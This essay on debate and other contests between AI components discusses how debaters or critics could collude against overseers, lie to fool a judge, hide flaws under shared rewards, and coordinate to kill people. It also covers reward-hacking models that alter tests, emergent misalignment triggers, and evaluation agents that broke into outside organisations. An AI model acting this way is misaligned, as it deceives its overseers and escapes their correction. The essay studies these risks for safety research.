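The overseers would welcome the solver's explanations and the critic's reports of real mistakes, but would object to lies from either. The solver's lies are worse if they persuade the judge to accept a wrong answer, because training then makes such answers more common and users may later act on them. If the critic persuades the judge to reject a correct answer, the immediate damage is a misleading reward. When the judge is a person, both kinds of lie also deceive an overseer directly.

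Overseers can read the debates, but the lies that succeed are the ones the judge failed to recognise. In a prover–verifier game with an answer key, a program labels these lies, and the next verifier can learn from them. Debate is meant for questions without an answer key, so a debater is rewarded for a lie that would fool the judge unless the other debater exposes it before the judge decides.

During training, the overseers rely on the honest side winning often enough that answering correctly is the better strategy. If the judge is too weak or the opponent can't find the error, little else in the method protects the overseers. Debate is a backup safeguard if they have other evidence that the model is honest, or if people can check its answers before acting on them. A company that uses the answers only because the model won its debates is relying on the opponent to have found every lie the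 judge would have believed.

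## How a contest between components can turn against the overseers

Overseers who rely on one component to expose another's mistakes assume that the first will keep trying to do so. That assumption can fail even if the judge is competent. The components may collude, or cooperate against the overseers. Or a model trained to act as an adversary within the contest may start to act as one outside it.

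### How rivals could reach an agreement

Yudkowsky's argument about collusion draws on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If they play once and can't make binding promises, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. People who set two AIs against each other often hope to keep them in a position like this.

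Programs that can read each other's code may be able to avoid mutual defection. Suppose two players each submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate. Neither player can gain by switching to a program that defects, because the other player's program would detect the difference and defect too. Yudkowsky notes in Arbital's *AI safety mindset* that researchers have formalised robust cooperation of this general kind. He concludes that superintelligences can probably coordinate, and complains that people who propose to control AIs by setting them against each other simply imagine the AIs giving up.

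Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. One AI designs nanotechnology and has a secret goal of filling the universe with staples. A second AI checks the designs and has a secret goal of filling the universe with paperclips. The designer commits itself to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its designs through, which it can do without knowing the checker's goal. If the checker can verify this commitment, it approves a dangerous design, and each AI gets half the universe instead of nothing.

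Yudkowsky says minds of human-level intelligence could not make this deal, because the checker has to verify the designer's commitment. He also thinks people could not join such a deal, since they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. For readers who distrust the decision theory, he offers a simpler version in which the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence inside its plans. A superhuman checker could see that this new AI would divide the universe between the designer and the checker.

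Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate, disagreed with Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He expects early powerful AIs to be so messy that they can understand each other's code only as people would, largely by watching how it behaves. He also argues that checks on AIs need not depend on the AIs' incentives, because trainers can use gradient descent to select for models that compete, for example by searching until they find one that raises compelling objections to another's proposals. Yudkowsky therefore has to show both that AIs would cooperate and that the behaviour trainers can select for would not work as a check.

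The debate experiments by Kenton and colleagues give Christiano some support. Their critic learned not to concede because it got no reward for conceding. The failures they reported came from players exploiting the judge rather than colluding with each other. But those models were far weaker than the ones Yudkowsky has in mind, so the experiments don't test his argument.

Selection also acts only on what a model does in training. Christiano accepts that, above some level of capability, an AI with almost any motivation might perform well in training to preserve its influence. A critic like that would raise good objections during training but might stop afterward if someone offered it more of what it wanted.

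What counts as a better offer depends on what the critic wants. Half the universe wouldn't tempt a critic that cares only about the verdict in the current debate, since it would receive its share after the debate had ended. Training won't necessarily produce longer-term goals, but it might. A model with such goals could behave in exactly the same way during the debate, so overseers would need evidence about its goals besides its record as a critic.

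### Rewards that debaters can share

A scoring rule can give a debater a reason to keep quiet even if the debater cares only about its score. In *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, Vojtěch Kovařík warns that well-meaning changes to the rules can do this. For example, designers might penalise both debaters when a debate is inconclusive, or reward both when both have proposed a good answer. He thinks these changes would probably improve discussions between people but would very likely break debate as a safety method.

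Suppose each debater's answer contains a flaw, and each debater can expose the other's flaw or stay silent. The winner gets one point, the loser gets none, and a draw is worth half a point to each. The designers then add a bonus for both debaters whenever the judge finds nothing wrong with either answer.

| What the debaters do | Rewards without a bonus | Rewards with a bonus of 0.2 | Rewards with a bonus of 0.6 |
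|---|---|---|---|
| Both expose a flaw | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| One exposes a flaw, the other is silent | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Both stay silent | 0.5 each | 0.7 each | 1.1 each |

Without a bonus, each debater does better by exposing the flaw, whatever the other does. The rewards always add up to one, so no deal can benefit both.

With a bonus of 0.2, each debater is still individually better off exposing the flaw, but both would prefer that neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the overseers are safe only if the debaters can't coordinate.

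With a bonus of 0.6, a debater whose opponent stays silent gets 1.1 for staying silent and 1 for speaking, so mutual silence is now an equilibrium. The debaters could reach it by trial and error in ordinary training, without reading each other's code or making a deal.

In Kovařík's example, a debater notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in its opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would improve the debater's chance of winning by 5% but would also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. Suppose the debaters are otherwise evenly matched, and the improvement applies only if the judge isn't confused. A debater that points out the flaw wins with probability 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495. If a confused judge declares a draw worth half a point, the debater's expected reward is 0.545, compared with 0.5 for silence, so it reports the flaw. If confusion means that both debaters lose, its expected reward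 for reporting the flaw is 0.495, so it does better by staying silent.

Some of the games in earlier sections were not zero-sum either, for good reasons. In the game that Anil and colleagues studied, the prover and verifier both benefit when the verifier accepts a true claim, which is also what the overseers want. Paulus and colleagues dropped the zero-sum rule so that their attacker could not win by making the defender produce gibberish. A shared reward harms the overseers when the components can earn it by doing something the overseers would object to, such as hiding a flaw. Designers who drop the zero-sum rule therefore have to look for every unintended outcome that raises both scores.

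### Opposite scores and compatible goals

Even if the scores are strictly zero-sum, the debaters may have learned to want something other than a high score. A commenter on Kovařík's essay imagined a judge who decides the debate by pressing a button. One debater learns to want a human finger near the button, while the other learns to want no current in the wire beneath it. These goals conflict throughout training because the judge's finger always completes the circuit. But both debaters would get what they want if they persuaded the judge to unplug the button and then press it.

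Different beliefs can have the same effect as different goals. In Kovařík's example, one person thinks a piece of food is chocolate and their enemy thinks it is poison, so both are happy for the first person to eat it. Similarly, two AIs with exactly opposite goals might agree on an action because they expect different results from it.

Kovařík answered that he had assumed the debaters were copies of each other, which should remove most of these differences. He also thought that any capable AI would pose the problem of tampering with the button, with or without an opponent, and that designers who rely on the second debater to prevent tampering have already made a mistake.

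Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for his work on nanotechnology, sees similarity as a danger. He argued in 2022 that designers can readily prevent collusion among AIs that answer questions, even superintelligent ones, if they set up conditions that make a conspiracy hard to form or sustain. He restates the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

| Condition | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
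|---|---|---|
| Number of AIs | Few | Many |
| Effect of one defector | The plan still works | The plan fails |
| Histories and objectives | Similar | Different or opposed |
| Communication | Free | Through a few narrow channels |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible | Single and hard to observe |
| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Not shared |

Drexler points out that designers would often choose the right-hand column anyway. Several different models give better answers than one, and critics with different training catch different mistakes. A fixed model that keeps no memory of earlier questions gives more consistent results and can't build trust with a partner over many rounds.

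Whether copies are safer depends on their goals. If each copy's goal is to win its own debates, the two have opposite goals, as Kovařík intended. If both have the goal of bringing about the same state of the world, such as more computers running their model, they have nothing to compete over. A debate in which one network plays both sides also meets several conditions that Drexler considers dangerous, because it has only two players, they have the same parameters, and each reads everything the other writes.

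### How much protection numbers provide

Suppose an AI proposes a dangerous plan, and each critic independently has a 10% chance of exposing it. The plan gets past one critic 90% of the time, ten critics 35% of the time, and 50 critics 0.5% of the time.

Suppose there is also a 5% chance that all the critics share a reason to stay silent, perhaps a goal they all picked up from the same training data. The plan then gets past 50 critics about 5.5% of the time, and adding more critics cannot bring this below 5%. Overseers would gain more by making the critics less alike than by adding another hundred of the same kind.

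One reader objected that a larger group can be harder to control. Authoritarian rulers keep their inner circles small because a rebel in a large circle can more easily find enough allies for a coup. Drexler replied that informers make large human conspiracies harder to maintain, and the reader accepted that there are examples on both sides. Whether a larger group is safer depends on how many members have to take part in the plot. A coup can succeed with half the generals, but a lie told in front of 50 critics fails if one exposes it and the judge listens. Drexler's argument therefore works better for AIs that only answer questions than for agents that could each do damage on their own.

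Yudkowsky thought it was hubris to imagine that people could get 20 much smarter entities to betray each other when all 20 could do better by cooperating. Drexler answered that this objection didn't address the conditions he had proposed, and that ruling out such a promising approach would require something like a theorem. Yudkowsky didn't expect anyone to produce a formal proof. He accepted that fairly weak AIs might fail to cooperate, but doubted that they could do anything powerful enough to stop other people from building stronger ones. Drexler thought AIs with narrow abilities could help people with engineering, planning and red-team exercises, and that this would build up defences before the stronger systems arrived.

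Two AIs with different plans for the universe can gain from working together against people, even if they would fight each other afterwards. Suppose each values control of the universe at 1 and being switched off at 0. If they kill everyone and toss a coin for the universe, each expects 0.5. If they wait for people to switch them both off, each gets 0. Another participant argued that such AIs are in a zero-sum contest, so any alliance between them would be temporary, but the alliance would only need to last until they had killed everyone.

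A third commenter sided with Drexler on large, carefully designed groups and with Yudkowsky on unrestricted two-player games such as debate. He expected the probability of collusion in such games to approach 100% as the AIs became more capable. He preferred to use AIs to give hints to a conventional algorithm. For example, an AI might suggest where a program should look first for the cheapest bridge design, while the program itself proves which designs it can rule out. A bad hint makes the program slower but can't make its answer wrong, so the AIs have little to gain by coordinating their hints.

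### Godzilla strategies

The alignment researcher John Wentworth's objection to these plans doesn't depend on collusion. In *Godzilla Strategies* (2022), he compares using one AI to oversee another with asking Godzilla to stop Mega-Godzilla from terrorising Japan, an image he borrowed from a comic essay about using software to correct faulty hardware. He argues that a mayor of Tokyo should reject the plan even if its supporters have an answer to every problem she can think of.

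Wentworth's reason is that something nobody thought of will go wrong, and the overseers will be unable to recover. They are using one AI to check another because they can't see the problems themselves, so if the checker fails, they have no other way to find out. The same applies to a debate, where the overseers depend on the debaters to notice errors, and to a plan in which one partly trustworthy AI builds the next. He worries that long discussions of known failures, such as collusion, encourage people to believe a plan will work once they have dealt with those failures.

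Several readers replied that engineers routinely build reliable systems out of unreliable parts. Storage companies, for example, keep extra copies of data and use codes that detect and repair errors. Wentworth answered that those engineers can use information theory to determine exactly which errors a code can correct, and that he would be much more optimistic about AI oversight if it had an equally good theory. Another reader added that reliability engineering assumes that parts mostly fail independently. In the example of the 50 critics, engineers with a good theory would know whether the chance of a shared failure was 5% or 50%, but nobody currently knows which it is for AI critics.

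A reader also objected that competition would help the weaker party, just as customers do better when companies compete for their money and voters do better when politicians face rivals. The reader added that setting AIs against each other doesn't add a monster, as the analogy implies, because the alternative is to run the same amount of AI as copies of one system. In the reader's view, two different systems at least give people a chance to favour the more helpful one. Wentworth replied that people would matter about as much as a fly buzzing around two fighting monsters.

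Both sides have a point, but about different stages of an AI's development and use. During training, the overseers control a model's rewards and decide whether to keep it, which gives them a lot of influence over which component wins. They can also recover from some failures. Kenton and colleagues had an answer key, so they could see their solver's accuracy fall. Wentworth's argument is much stronger for a powerful AI that is already acting in the world and whose work nobody can check without another AI.

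His considered view is also narrower than the joke suggests. He thinks a plan that had already solved the hard parts of alignment by other means would probably remain viable if designers added a contest between AIs. If they had excellent tools for understanding what happens inside a network, for example, those tools would provide nearly all of the safety. He expects the contest to add little, and thinks it could well do more harm than good by making the system more complex and brittle.

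### When training for one role affects another

Yudkowsky also mentioned that AIs that police each other have to think about other minds and about deception, which is a reason to avoid them even if they never collude. He would rather build one AI that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts to think about minds. In Arbital's three-way distinction, he prefers limitation to opposition.

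The concern is stronger when one network plays both the adversary and another role. In Self-RedTeam, the same model writes the attacks and answers them. Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover that alternates between being helpful and being sneaky. Training adjusts the same parameters for both roles, so what the model learns as an adversary could affect how it treats its users.

Research on emergent misalignment gives some reason to expect this. Betley and colleagues introduced the term in 2025 for cases in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. They trained GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't warn the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and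 colleagues, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers were misaligned in ordinary tests, rising to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two comparison datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset seemed to cause broad misalignment. The researchers suggested that insecure code gives no sign of malice when the user has asked for it. If they are right, a sneaky prover might also be fairly safe, because it writes wrong solutions only when told to.

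### Giving the model permission

Anthropic tested a similar idea in November 2025 on models that had learned to exploit faults in their training tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to write a program might change the tests so that they always pass. According to a paper by Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat in realistic reinforcement learning also became misaligned in other ways. Further safety training on conversations eliminated the misalignment on tests that resembled conversations, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

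The researchers then told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model could still cheat, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%, even though the tests didn't include the permission. Anthropic has since begun using the technique to train its Claude models. The proposed explanation is that models learn from ordinary text to associate cheating with being untrustworthy, so a model that cheats without permission learns that it is an untrustworthy character. Permission allows it to cheat and still be a helpful assistant that does as people ask.

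Two later studies support parts of this account. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) built a simple training environment in which models learn to cheat, and reproduced both the spread of misalignment and its reduction by inoculation prompting. It also tried to prevent the spread by training the model on invented documents to change what it believed. This failed, although the model's behaviour suggested that it had adopted the belief. The same kind of training worked when the goal was to create a new association instead of overriding an old one.

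In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models had to write an arithmetic expression but could cheat by tampering with the program that checked it. When the training prompt included an extra instruction, both models cheated nearly all the time. When the researchers removed the instruction for testing, the cheating almost disappeared. The models had tied the behaviour to the instruction, which is what the designers of a sneaky role would want.

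### What remains behind the instruction

A model that misbehaves only after a certain instruction may still misbehave across a wide range of topics once it receives that instruction. Dubiński and colleagues found this pattern with several remedies for emergent misalignment. They asked models general questions, such as how to make money quickly, then repeated them with cues from the training data.

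| Training | Misaligned answers without a cue | Misaligned answers with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o on insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary conversations | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |

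In the first three rows, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as Python code. In the last row, it was a note that the answer was for a class and had a legitimate purpose. This kind of permission had seemed to make the training harmless, but it had become a trigger for misalignment. The effect varies between models. GPT-4o showed only 0.3% misalignment after the same training with the same kind of cue.

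Another of their experiments comes closer to a sneaky prover. They instructed GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions and to respond truthfully and helpfully to every other request, then trained it on wrong answers it had written. They discarded every answer containing a word that began with "a" so that the model would have something to learn from its own writing.

They then asked the model general questions with the original instruction still in place. That instruction told it to answer such questions truthfully, but about 11.6% of its answers were misaligned. The figure was 21.6% when the training answers came from a different model. The model trained on its own answers showed no misalignment with a similar instruction, or with one that told it to give correct answers. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own outputs, so 11.6% is probably the better guide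 to a sneaky prover, although training on its own answers did not help Qwen3-32B much.

Including written reasoning in the training data may also help. When the researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on another model's wrong answers, 18.4% of its later answers were misaligned under the original instruction. This fell to 3.1% when the training data included the reasoning behind each wrong answer. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reasoning works as a longer form of permission, because it explains that the user wanted a wrong answer. But the rate was still only 6.3% when they removed the reasoning from this second dataset and trained on the answers alone, so some other difference between the datasets must account for most of the improvement.

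Sometimes the triggers were hard to predict. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched facts about Adolf Hitler's life, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. During training, they included an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. When tested without the instruction, most of these models almost never claimed to be Hitler, while models trained without it did so 31% of the time. When tested with the instruction, they claimed to be Hitler nearly every time. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters. An overseer who tells a deployed model that it is *not* the sneaky prover might therefore bring back the behaviour she wants to avoid.

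Random testing will probably miss a trigger that few ordinary requests resemble. The overseers of a sneaky prover have an advantage because they wrote the instruction and can test the model with it, close variations on it, and its opposite.

### Assigned and unassigned adversaries

These experiments trained models on insecure code, poisonous recipes, false trivia answers and cheating. None trained a red-team attacker or a sneaky prover, so they offer only indirect evidence about whether an openly assigned adversarial role is safe.

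In the version of the prover–verifier game without roles, the prover became deceptive even though the designers avoided asking for deception. If permission limits the spread of deception as it does the spread of cheating, this prover is more likely to become deceptive elsewhere than one told to deceive.

The critic that Kenton and colleagues told to be honest may be a worse case. It earned its reward by disobeying, which is the reverse of inoculation prompting. It behaved much like the critic told to argue against the solver, but the results on permission suggest that the disobedient critic could be more likely to ignore other instructions outside the debates.

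An openly assigned role therefore looks safer than an unassigned one for a model that people will use, as long as the overseers control who can invoke the role. Training a separate attacker, as Paulus and colleagues did, makes the defender safer still, because its parameters never have to produce an attack, but the overseers then have to guard or delete the attacker. If Drexler is right that similar systems collude more easily, a separate attacker with different training is also less likely to collude with the defender than a copy of the defender would be.

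People who give an agent permission to attack in an evaluation mean it to cover only the systems in the test, but the agent may attack others too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents with attack tasks in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company outside the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation in August. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during evaluations that same year.
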